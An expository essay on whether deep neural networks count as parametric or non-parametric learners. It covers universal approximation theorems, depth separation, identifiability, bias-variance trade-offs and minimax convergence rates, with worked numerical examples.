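# Deep neural networks as non-parametric learners

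## What it means to fix a functional form

A deep neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable values, which training sets so that the formula's outputs match a collection of examples. Statisticians call a learning method parametric if it commits in advance to a particular shape of equation, and non-parametric if it does not. Deep neural networks fit neither category well, because a network has a fixed formula and a finite number of values, as in a parametric method, yet the same formula can follow a straight line, a wave or a jagged edge, depending on the data.

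A model is a rule that predicts an output y from an input x. Its parameters are the numbers in the rule that are determined by the data. Its functional form is the type of equation that someone assumes links x to y before seeing any data. For example, suppose the data are 61 noise-free points on the curve y = x², spaced 0.1 apart from x = −3 to x = 3. An analyst who suspects a parabola writes y = a + bx + cx², which has three parameters. Least squares, which picks the values with the smallest sum of squared errors, returns a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. These values fit the data perfectly, and three of the points would have been enough to find them.

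An analyst who fits a straight line to the same data does much worse. The best line is flat, at a height of 3.1 (the average output), and it misses the points at either end by 5.9. More points from the same interval would not help, because a line stays straight whatever its slope and intercept. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) write that a parametric method needs far less data when the assumed form is right, but typically converges to the best approximation within that form when it is wrong. They add that the wrong form may still do better on a small training set, because a very flexible method's answer depends too heavily on the particular examples in the set.

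Nearest-neighbour prediction is about the simplest method that assumes no functional form. Training consists of storing the examples. To predict at a new x, the method finds the k stored inputs closest to x and averages their outputs (or, if the outputs are categories, takes each category's share among the k). With k = 1, it copies the output of the closest example. At x = 1.23, the closest stored input is 1.2, so the prediction is 1.44, while the true value is 1.51. Between −3 and 3, the error stays below 0.3, and it shrinks as the points become denser.

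The choice of k in k-nearest neighbours matters a good deal when the data are noisy. Murphy (2012), in *Machine Learning*, shows that k = 1 makes no errors on the training data but gives a ragged prediction surface, while setting k to the size of the whole data set predicts the majority category everywhere. He also cites Cover and Hart's classical result that, with unlimited data, the method can come within a factor of two of the best possible error rate. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, goes further and calls the k = 1 version consistent under mild conditions, meaning that it eventually reaches the optimal predictor. That claim is too strong for noisy categories, because a single neighbour's label is noisy however close the neighbour lies.

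### A network and its training

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, with values flowing only from the input towards the output. Each layer consists of units, which multiply their inputs by weights, add up the products and a constant called the bias, and pass the sum through a fixed non-linear function called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer's results are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer combines its inputs into a prediction. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them. Without the activation function, the network would reduce to a single linear equation, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

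For one input and one hidden layer of m ReLU units, the formula is

f(x) = d + v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + vₘ·ReLU(wₘx + bₘ).

Each term is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other, so the sum is a chain of straight segments. The w's and b's set where the kinks are, and the v's help set how sharply the line turns at each one.

Twelve hidden units, with 37 parameters in all, are enough to approximate the parabola x² between −3 and 3. Two units have an output weight of 0.5 and kinks at zero, one rising to the right and the other to the left. The other ten have an output weight of 1 and kinks at ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±2.5. The resulting chain of line segments equals x² at every multiple of 0.5 from −3 to 3 and lies above it by at most 0.0625 between those points.

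Nobody sets the weights of a real network by hand. Training begins from random values and uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the current predictions miss the training outputs; the average squared error is a standard choice. Gradient descent then computes, for every parameter, the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, and moves the parameter a small step downhill:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope.

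Suppose a model has one parameter, c, and predicts y as cx². With a single training example at x = 2, y = 4, the loss is (4c − 4)². If c starts at 0, the slope of the loss is −32, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves c to 0.32. The slope there is −21.76, so the next step moves c to about 0.54, and further steps bring it closer to 1. Training a network adjusts all its parameters this way at once. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers, and stochastic gradient descent saves time by estimating them from a small random batch of examples at each step.

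The table compares the three methods at inputs not among the 61 training points. The network column uses the hand-set weights; a trained network would have kinks in different places and somewhat different errors.

| Input x | Quadratic (equal to the true value) | Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | ReLU network, 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.37 | 5.62 | 5.76 | 5.67 |
| 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
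| 2.84 | 8.07 | 7.84 | 8.12 |

These differences are small for outputs that range from 0 to 9. Someone who saw only the predictions inside the interval would have trouble telling which method was given the parabolic form in advance.

### Four meanings of "non-parametric"

Whether a network counts as non-parametric depends on which definition one picks, and at least four are in use.

In the loosest sense of "non-parametric", nobody assumes the function's shape beforehand. Geman and colleagues use the word this way when they describe learning the boundary between two categories without presuming that it is, say, linear or quadratic. Networks fit this description in practice, and larger ones fit it better. A 12-unit ReLU network with one input is limited to a chain of at most 13 straight segments, but this limit stops mattering with enough units, because networks can approximate almost any continuous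 mapping.

Mathematically, a class of models is parametric if it is finite-dimensional and non-parametric otherwise (Meilă, *What are Non-Parametric models?*, 2023). Quadratics form a three-dimensional family because three numbers specify any one of them. No finite list of numbers can specify an arbitrary continuous function, so in that case the unknown parameter is the function itself. Moody (1991) notes in *The Effective Number of Parameters* that, as a result, finitely many parameters typically cannot reproduce an arbitrary target exactly in the non-parametric setting. A network of fixed size is parametric under this definition because its dimension is finite, whether it has 37 parameters or a trillion.

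A computer cannot handle infinitely many parameters, so Orbanz and Teh (2010), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, interpret "infinite-dimensional" as "of finite but unbounded dimension". The model uses finitely many dimensions for any given data set and may use more for a larger one. This leads to the definition Murphy uses, under which a model is non-parametric if its number of parameters grows with the amount of training data. Nearest-neighbour prediction stores 61 examples when trained on 61 and 610 when trained on 610. The 12-unit network has 37 parameters in both cases, so it is parametric under this definition too.

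That failure is less clear-cut than the one over dimension. People with more data usually train bigger networks, although they choose the new size themselves between training runs. Meilă makes a similar distinction for k in nearest neighbours, which she does not count as a parameter of the fitted function because the analyst does not estimate it from the data in the ordinary way. A network's effective complexity, meaning how much of its capacity a given fit uses, can also grow with the data. With the same number of weights, a large network can fit ten points with a nearly straight line and ten thousand with an intricate curve.

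Finally, some people use "non-parametric" to mean predicting from stored examples, which Murphy calls memory-based learning. If we delete the 61 points after training, the network predicts exactly as before, but the nearest-neighbour method can no longer predict. A network, at least as its formula is written, therefore doesn't meet this definition either.

A network of fixed size is non-parametric in the sense that it assumes no particular shape, but parametric by the other three definitions, which is enough to explain why teaching materials disagree. An introductory course may list it beside linear regression because its parameter count is fixed. Meilă classes networks with few parameters as parametric and "large, deep" ones as non-parametric. Meilă's *Big Data in Machine Learning* (2025) separates networks that are "not very large" from those that are large and overparametrised, meaning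 that they have more parameters than they need to fit the data. Neither lecture gives a size at which a network becomes non-parametric, and by the dimension-based definition in the same slides no such size could exist.

Larger models are more flexible, but their individual parameters mean less. A coefficient in a linear or logistic regression can be interpreted on its own, whereas a weight in a large network has very little meaning by itself. The Nuclear TALENT physics lecture notes *Parametric versus non-parametric models* call flexible models "non-parametric" for this reason. Individual weights are hard to interpret partly because networks are not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their weights and biases, leaves the function unchanged. The 12-unit network has about 479 million such orderings,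 all of which give the same curve.

Dive into Deep Learning bases a different argument for the non-parametric reading on the fact that overparametrised networks tend to fit their training data perfectly, as nearest-neighbour prediction with k = 1 does. It suggests that thinking of these networks as non-parametric can give more reliable intuitions. Exact fit is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary parametric model can also achieve it. In one of Murphy's examples, a polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients, enough to pass through all 21 data points, but its curve swings about between them. The more interesting resemblance between large networks and nearest neighbours is that both can fit every training point and still predict well.

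### What a method without a fixed form assumes

The 61 points do not determine the curve between them. The parabola y = x² passes through every point, but so does y = x² + 5 sin(10πx), because the sine is zero at each multiple of 0.1. At x = 1.25, the parabola gives 1.56 and the second function gives 6.56.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. The quadratic's form excludes the sine. Nearest-neighbour prediction excludes it by treating close inputs as having similar outputs. The 12-unit network has too few segments to oscillate thirty times across the interval. A much larger network has enough segments, so it is harder to explain why training would still tend to produce the smoother curve, and a good part of the theory of neural networks addresses this question.

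Every learner needs such a preference. The no-free-lunch theorem, which both textbooks credit to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, implies that no method is best for every problem. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, any learning algorithm generalises better on some distributions of data and worse on others. If the true function had been the sine curve, all three methods in the table would have done worse than one that assumed oscillation. Learning can still work in practice because, as Mukund (2021) points out in *Theoretical foundations of ML*, the theorem covers all possible distributions, whereas machine learning assumes that the training set is representative of the data to come. The theorem does imply that a learner's success depends at least partly on how well its assumptions match the problem.

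Nearest-neighbour prediction makes its assumptions through the distance measure, where they are easy to overlook. An exercise in Murphy's book illustrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With k = 1, the method misclassifies 3.8% of the first 1,000 test images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the error rate unchanged, although a person could not read the shuffled digits. This is because Euclidean distance adds up squared differences pixel by pixel and ignores which pixels are next to each other. A distance that took the layout of the image into account would give different predictions from the same examples, and probably better ones, since neighbouring pixels in real handwriting are related.

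### Generalisation and extrapolation

Generalisation is accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Geman and colleagues note that the term comes from psychology. Researchers usually measure it by training on part of the data and counting the errors on the rest. In the running example, the new inputs would fall between −3 and 3, and the quadratic, the nearest neighbours and the network would all do well.

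Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the training data's region or distribution. At x = 5, the three methods make very different predictions, and testing on inputs from inside the interval does not reveal this.

It is harder to see where the data stop when there are many inputs than when there is one. Murphy gives the example of data spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube. To capture 10% of the examples, a box around a new point must span about 80% of the range of every input, and to capture 1% it must span 63%. A new input can therefore come from the training distribution and still lie far from nearly all the examples. For this reason Geman and colleagues class difficult perception tasks as problems of extrapolation. By the definitions given here, such tasks still call for generalisation as long as the distribution stays the same. Held-back data can then measure how well a method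 performs on them, whereas held-back data from between −3 and 3 cannot measure how well it performs at x = 5.

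## How one formula can represent almost any mapping

The 12-unit network followed the parabola because its kinks were in suitable places. With other weights, the same formula follows other curves. Mathematicians have proved that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation. For functions of a single input, the proof uses little more than straight lines.

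### Building a curve from bumps

Three ReLU units make a triangular bump. For a bump that peaks at 0.3 and reaches zero at 0.2 and 0.4, the formula is

10·ReLU(x − 0.2) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.3) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.4).

All three terms are zero to the left of x = 0.2. The first term then rises with slope 10 and reaches 1 at x = 0.3, where the second term changes the slope of the sum to −10. The sum returns to zero at x = 0.4 and stays there because the third term cancels the slope. Multiplying the formula by a number changes the height of the bump.

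We can place a bump at each of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and give each one the target's height at its centre. Between neighbouring centres, one bump falls while the other rises, and their sum is a straight line. The full sum is therefore a series of connected line segments that matches the target at all eleven centres. By changing the heights and spacing, we can produce any other piecewise linear curve.

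If the target is x² and the interval from 0 to 1 has m equal pieces, the chain's greatest error is 1/(4m²), halfway along each piece. Ten pieces give 0.0025 and a hundred give 0.000025. The bumps share kinks, so there is no need for three units each. Ten units are enough for ten pieces:

0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9).

The argument extends to every continuous target on a closed interval. Such a target has no jumps, so for any tolerance, the pieces can be made short enough that the target changes by less than the tolerance within each one. The chain then stays within that tolerance of the target. A rougher target needs more units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives a version with units that jump from 0 to 1. If the target never changes faster than C per unit of input, C/ε of these step units (rounded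 up) keep the error below ε. For x² between 0 and 1, C is 2, so this construction needs 800 step units to match the accuracy of ten ReLU units.

The same approach needs a very large number of units when there are many inputs. For d inputs, Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction that cuts the unit cube into cells of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d ReLU units in two hidden layers. With δ = 0.1, that is about a hundred units for two inputs and ten billion for ten.

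### The general theorems

One hidden layer is enough for any number of inputs, as Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. His theorem requires a continuous sigmoidal activation function σ, meaning one that tends to 1 as its argument goes to plus infinity and to 0 as it goes to minus infinity. For any such σ, any continuous target f on the unit cube and any ε > 0, there is a finite sum

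G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N)

with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. Here yⱼ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and θⱼ is a bias. The theorem puts no limit on the number of units N or on the size of the weights. A ReLU is not sigmoidal, because it grows without limit, but ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is, so the result carries over to ReLU networks with twice as many units.

Cybenko argues by contradiction, assuming that these sums cannot get close to some continuous function. Standard results in functional analysis then imply that some nonzero distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube makes every possible unit average to zero. A unit with very large weights is nearly a step, so the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut must also have a total mass of zero. Cybenko shows that this is only possible if the mass is zero everywhere, which is a contradiction.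 The proof shows that a suitable network exists but doesn't provide its weights.

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, assumed less about the activation function. If it is continuous, bounded and not constant, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on any closed and bounded set, again with a small error at every point. A companion theorem shows that if the inputs follow a probability distribution, a bounded and non-constant activation function is enough to make the mean squared error as small as desired for any target with a finite mean square, even a discontinuous one. Hornik concluded that networks are universal approximators because of their layered architecture, not the choice of activation function.

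Two years later, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) established the exact condition in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. They proved that networks whose activation function is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval can approximate every continuous function on every closed and bounded set if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 3, for example, fails because every unit then computes a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the inputs, and so does any sum of units, however many there are.

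The bias is also essential. Leshno and colleagues consider a network with sine as its activation function and no bias, so each unit computes sin(wx). Every sum of these units is antisymmetric about zero, so none can approximate cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a bias solves the problem, because cos(x) = sin(x + π/2).

For the other half of the theorem, they show that a network can imitate polynomials. Take the exponential as the activation function and consider

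100·e^(0.1x) + 100·e^(−0.1x) − 200.

This network, with two hidden units, stays within 0.0009 of x² everywhere between 0 and 1. Similar differences between units, with smaller input weights and larger output weights, approximate the other powers of x for any smooth activation function that is not a polynomial. Weierstrass proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed interval, so networks with enough hidden units can too.

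Polynomials and sums of steps are therefore universal approximators too. Universality alone cannot explain the success of neural networks, because methods that often do worse are also universal. For example, the degree-20 polynomial that swings between its 21 data points belongs to a universal family.

### How many units it takes

A polynomial model adds up fixed functions (1, x, x² and so on) and fits only their coefficients. A network also adjusts the functions themselves, because training can change the weights inside each unit.

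Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked out what this is worth. His bound depends on how much the target oscillates. A Fourier representation writes the target f as a combination of waves, where the wave with frequency vector ω has strength |f̂(ω)|. Barron multiplies each strength by the size of the frequency and adds up the results:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

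If C_f is finite, then for every n there is a network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units whose squared error, averaged over a ball of radius r, is at most

(2rC_f)² / n.

The proof treats the target as an average over infinitely many units. The average of n units drawn at random from the right distribution approximates the target, as a poll approximates the opinion of a population, with a squared error that shrinks as 1/n.

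The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the exponent of n, but it does for sums of n fixed functions. Barron proves that for any n functions chosen in advance, some target with the same limit on C_f leaves a squared error of at least the order of n^(−2/d). When there are many inputs, waves of a given frequency can run in exponentially many independent directions, and a fixed list that leaves some of them out will miss targets that oscillate in those directions. A hidden unit avoids this problem because its direction can be adjusted to fit the target.

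Suppose there are ten inputs and we want to cut the squared error to a hundredth of its current value. Under Barron's bound, a network needs 100 times as many units. With fixed functions, the lower limit on the error falls only as n^(−1/5), where n is the number of functions, so in the worst case we need about ten billion times as many. The same worst-case limit applies to a network whose hidden weights are fixed before it sees the data, so that training changes only the output weights.

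The bound can still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C_f. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C_f is at most √d, so the bound on a ball of radius 1 is 4d/n, and doubling the number of inputs doubles the units required. Barron points out that C_f is often exponentially large in d, as it typically is for functions that depend only on the distance from the origin (the bell-shaped function is an exception). The bound then requires exponentially many units. Ordinary smoothness makes C_f finite, but it can still be very large. Barron's result is best read as identifying a class of functions that networks can approximate with relatively few units even when there are many inputs. It leaves open how many practical problems belong to that class.

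### What depth adds

So far one hidden layer has been enough, although practical networks have many. Depth can greatly reduce the number of units for some targets, as a sawtooth shows. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now feed its output into a second copy of T. While x goes from 0 to 0.5, the second copy's input runs from 0 to 1 and it traces a complete triangle. While x goes from 0.5 to 1, its input runs back from 1 to 0 and it traces another. Two layers thus give two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, and k layers give 2^k.

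A single hidden layer gains at most one kink per unit, so it needs far more units to draw the same curve exactly.

| Layers of two units | Hidden units in total | Straight pieces | Units needed in one hidden layer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) states the general rule that adding two sawtooth functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply the numbers. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) used this kind of counting to prove a limit on how well shallower networks can approximate deeper ones. For every whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that smaller networks approximate poorly. Any ReLU network with at most k layers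 and at most 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64 on this function over the unit cube.

The gap grows slowly at first. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, and the theorem only requires the shallower one to have more than 1,024. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units and the shallower one needs more than a million. Other separations need much less depth. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a 2016 result by Eldan and Shamir that two hidden layers can represent certain functions of many inputs with a moderate number of units, but one hidden layer needs exponentially many even to approximate them.

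Whether depth allows a smaller network also depends on how size is measured. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm that reflects the size of the weights instead of counting units. By this measure, the size needed for the k-fold sawtooth grows exponentially in k however deep the network is, and depth brings little or no benefit. This is because the sawtooth is steep. T has slopes of 2 and −2, and applying it ten times in a row gives slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. If T is shrunk to a sixth of its height, applying it a second time adds no new teeth and gives a triangle of height 1/18. The sawtooth is therefore good evidence that depth can reduce the number of units needed, but much weaker evidence that depth helps with the gentler functions that people may more often want to learn.

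### What a small network can always do

All the universality theorems let the network grow as the tolerance shrinks. A network of fixed size has limits, whatever its depth. Telgarsky also shows that if enough data points have random yes-or-no labels, then with high probability every setting of a fixed network's weights gets at least a quarter of them wrong. The number of points needed grows roughly with the number of parameters times the square of the number of layers.

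A much weaker guarantee does hold for networks of a fixed size. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare the best network of a given size with the best constant prediction. The best constant is the mean of the output Y, and its mean squared error is the variance of Y. They work at the population level, meaning they consider the best weights for the full data distribution and ignore the problem of estimating them from a sample.

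Their first theorem covers any network with at least one hidden layer, a linear output and a smoothed-step activation function such as the sigmoid. If the mean of Y depends on the inputs X at all, and X has a probability density, the best such network has a smaller mean squared error than the constant prediction. For ReLU networks, X needs no density, but the last hidden layer must have at least two units. The proof starts from a flat cut through the input space, with a different mean of Y on each side. A single steep unit (or a pair of ReLUs) can approximate a step at that cut, and the output weight and bias set the two levels.

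The second theorem is a partial converse about models that are smooth in their parameters and identifiable. For each such model that can represent a constant (and meets some technical conditions), there are data in which Y depends on X and yet the best fit is the constant. Logistic regression is an example. For one input, it predicts

s(α + βx), where s(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ),

and has two parameters. A network with one hidden unit has four:

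γ + δ·s(α + βx).

Let X follow a standard normal distribution, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.6 when X is further than 0.674 from zero and with probability 0.4 otherwise. Each case covers half the data, so Y is 1 half the time overall. Always predicting 0.5 therefore gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and predicting the true probabilities would reduce it to 0.24.

Logistic regression cannot reduce the error below 0.25 here. A gentle slope gains about as much on one side of zero as it loses on the other, and a steep one forces the predictions towards 0 and 1, far from the true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The one-unit network can place a steep step at 0.674 and use γ and δ to predict 0.467 to the left and 0.6 to the right. This reduces the error to 0.2467, a third of the possible improvement. Adding a term in x² to the logistic model would help here, but the larger model would still be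 identifiable, and it would fail on some other pattern. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove the same for linear regression on any fixed list of non-redundant features, if X takes enough different values.

### Why identifiability makes the difference

If an identifiable model with d parameters starts at the constant prediction 0.5, small changes to its parameters can move the predictions in only d independent directions. If X takes more than d + 1 values, some patterns in the data are uncorrelated with all of these directions. When Y follows such a pattern weakly enough, small parameter changes do not improve the predictions. Chatterjee and Sudijono also assume that functions close to the constant have parameters close to the constant's own, which rules out an improvement from parameters farther away.

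The four-parameter network violates this assumption. When δ = 0 and γ = 0.5, it returns 0.5 for every α and β, so a plane of parameter settings gives the same constant function. From any point on that plane, increasing δ slightly adds a small multiple of an S-shaped curve determined by α and β. The constant function can therefore change in infinitely many ways, at least one of which correlates with the data.

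Non-identifiability alone does not ensure that a model always beats the constant. Writing the intercept of a logistic regression as α₁ + α₂ makes the model non-identifiable, because only the sum matters, but it adds no new functions and the model still fails on the data above. Together, the two theorems show that a smooth model can always beat the constant only if it breaks at least one of the second theorem's conditions, and networks break identifiability. Their improvement over the constant may still be tiny.

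A larger network's weights can be changed in more ways without changing its function. Besides the reordering of hidden units, ReLU networks have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. For example, ReLU(2x − 2) equals 2·ReLU(x − 1). The 12-unit network has one such free scale for each unit, which leaves 25 of its 37 parameters to affect the curve locally: 12 kink positions, 12 changes of slope and a constant. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite a proof that for some ReLU architectures, reordering and scaling are the only changes of weights that preserve every function. Particular functions can allow other changes, such as when a unit's output weight is zero and its incoming weights can therefore take any values. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics,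 studies how such redundancy affects learning.

### What the theorems leave out

None of these results shows that training finds the right weights. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning", and Cybenko's proof does not specify the weights. Barron went somewhat further by showing that one can choose the units one at a time and keep the 1/n rate. But he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for his class of targets in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

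For networks fitted to N noisy examples, Barron adds a term of order (nd/N)·log N to the approximation error. Ten times as many units make the approximation term ten times smaller and the added term ten times larger, so statistical theories of neural networks have to balance the two.

The guarantee of a small error at every point also applies only within the region. The ten ReLU units and the two exponential units both approximate x² between 0 and 1, and their outputs differ by at most 0.0025 on that interval. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, the ReLU network gives 18.1 and the exponential network gives 108.6.

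## The view that networks are non-parametric regression estimators

Many statisticians treat a trained network as a regression estimator, a rule that uses noisy examples to estimate the average output at each input. This average, called the regression function, minimizes expected squared error. A network of fixed size cannot get close to every regression function, but an analyst with more data can train a larger network. Geman and colleagues therefore count networks among the non-parametric estimators, most of which they describe as "a sequence of parametric estimators indexed by sample size".

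### Bias and variance

Suppose we could collect many independent training sets of the same size and train a model on each. The predictions at a given input would scatter around their average. If f is the prediction from one training set, f̄ is the average prediction over all training sets and g is the true regression function, then

average of (f − g)² = (f̄ − g)² + average of (f − f̄)².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error in the average prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular examples in the training set.

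Nearest-neighbour prediction shows the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose we again use the 61 points on the parabola y = x², add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output, and predict at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Averaging over k neighbours divides the noise variance by k, but it also includes points higher up the parabola, which bias the prediction upwards.

| Neighbours, k | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
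|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 0.2004 |
| 13 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 0.097 |
| 21 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.182 |
| 61 | 9.61 | 0.016 | 9.63 |

The best odd value of k is 13. With more data the best k would be larger, although the 13th neighbour would also be closer.

The number of hidden units plays a similar role in a network. Geman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on noisy images of handwritten digits, usually using 50 independent training sets to estimate bias and variance separately. As they added hidden units, the bias fell and the variance mostly rose. The variance dipped again in the largest networks, which had up to 24 units, and the researchers suspected that this was partly due to incomplete training.

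Training time also affected prediction error. A network with only four hidden units made its best predictions after about 100 steps of gradient descent. Further steps improved the fit to the training data, but variance grew faster than bias shrank. Stopping early therefore limits a network's effective complexity without removing any parameters. This is one reason the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. The trade-off between bias and variance does not by itself explain why some very large networks fit their training data exactly and still predict well.

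### Letting the network grow

A network of fixed size can remain biased however much data arrives. To address this, the analyst can use a sieve, a sequence of model families that are enlarged as the data grow. Geman and colleagues credit the method to Grenander and cite White's 1990 work for the result that networks are consistent, meaning they converge to the true regression function, when their size grows at a suitable rate.

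The proof first fixes the number of hidden units at M. For any one setting of the weights, the law of large numbers implies that the average loss on the training data approaches the expected loss on new data. This does not cover the fitted network, because its weights were chosen using the same training data. The proof therefore uses a uniform law of large numbers, under which the training loss is close to the expected loss for all networks with M units at once. The fitted network is then nearly as good as the best of these networks. As M grows, the best network's error goes to zero by universal approximation. But if M grows too quickly, the uniform law fails and the variance stays large.

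Consistency is a weak guarantee because it sets no limit on how much data a method needs. Later work derived rates for both the approximation error and the estimation error. For example, *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks* uses Fourier series to bound the approximation error for smooth functions and then adds a bound on the estimation error. Barron's bound for networks fitted to noisy examples also has a term for each error.

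### The best possible rate

How quickly the error can fall depends on the target's smoothness, b, and the number of inputs, d. Roughly, a target of smoothness b has b bounded derivatives, though b can be a fraction.

Local averaging gives the right formula. Suppose we predict by averaging the outputs of all the examples within a distance h. For a target of smoothness b (up to 2, in the middle of evenly spread data), the bias is of order h^b, so the squared bias is of order h^(2b). The neighbourhood contains on the order of n·h^d examples, which makes the variance of order 1/(n·h^d). A small h reduces the bias and a large h reduces the variance. The two are equal when h is of order n^(−1/(2b+d)), and the squared error is then of order

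n^(−2b/(2b+d)).

For smoother targets, fitting a polynomial within each neighbourhood instead of averaging gives the same formula. Stone showed in 1982 that this is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can converge faster for the worst target of smoothness b. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), least-squares ReLU networks with suitable architectures reach Stone's rate, but without further assumptions they cannot avoid its dependence on d.

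This dependence is called the curse of dimensionality. The table shows how many times more data the best method needs when b = 2.

| Inputs, d | Exponent | To halve the squared error | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 2 | −0.67 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 5 | −0.44 | 4.8 times | 178 times |
| 20 | −0.17 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 100 | −0.04 | 67 million times | 10²⁶ times |

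Liu, Boukai and Shang (2019), in *Optimal Nonparametric Inference via Deep Neural Network*, worked out how a network should grow to reach this rate. If every hidden layer has T units, their bound on the squared error is of the order of

T^(−2b/d) + T/n,

plus a third term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. They balance when T is of order n^(d/(2b+d)). With b = 2, ten times as much data calls for layers 1.6 times as wide if there is one input, and 6.8 times as wide if there are 20.

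The estimator of Liu and colleagues is a network only in a formal sense. They fit a spline, a curve or surface made of polynomial pieces, and then write down the weights of a network that imitates it. The result shows that networks of this size include an optimal estimator, but not that training would find one.

The minimax rate also describes the worst target, and practical problems can be much easier. Geman and colleagues describe how General Motors used CART, a method that repeatedly splits the input space into boxes, to study a new way of casting engine parts. The data covered 80 process variables but only 470 examples, far too few to learn an arbitrary function of 80 inputs. After the statisticians adapted CART to conditions in the factory, it nevertheless identified settings that reduced the scrap rate by more than 75%. The relation between the settings and the outcome must have been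 simpler than the worst case.

### Targets built from functions of few variables

In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) identified one kind of simplicity that networks can exploit. He assumes that the target is a composition of several steps. Each step may produce many values, but each value depends on only a few values from the step before. For example, a function of 20 inputs might combine them in pairs to give ten numbers, combine those in pairs to give five, and continue until one number is left.

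Let every value in step i depend on at most tᵢ variables and have smoothness bᵢ. Later steps can make the target rougher, so Schmidt-Hieber defines an effective smoothness bᵢ*, which is bᵢ multiplied by min(b, 1) for every later step. The rate is set by the hardest step:

φ = the largest of n^(−2bᵢ*/(2bᵢ* + tᵢ)).

The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. If every step in the pairing example has smoothness 2, the rate is n^(−2/3), and halving the error takes about 2.8 times the data instead of 64 times. A rough final step slows the rate. For example, taking the square root of the result adds a step of smoothness 1/2, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. The effective smoothness of the earlier steps then falls from 2 to 1, so the rate becomes n^(−1/2) and halving the error takes four times the data.

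The theorem has several conditions:

- The examples are independent, with inputs in the unit cube and normally distributed noise in the outputs.
- All weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and the network's outputs have a fixed bound at least as large as the target's.
- The number of hidden layers is at least a certain multiple of log n, and at most of order nφ.
- Every hidden layer has at least on the order of nφ units.
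- The number of nonzero parameters is of order nφ·log n.
- The training error is close to the smallest that any network in this class can achieve.

If the depth is of order log n, the squared error is at most a constant times φ·log³n. Schmidt-Hieber proves that no method can improve on φ for these targets, as long as the inputs are spread over the whole cube and no step depends on more variables than an earlier stage provides. The network therefore does as well as any method can, apart from the logarithmic factor.

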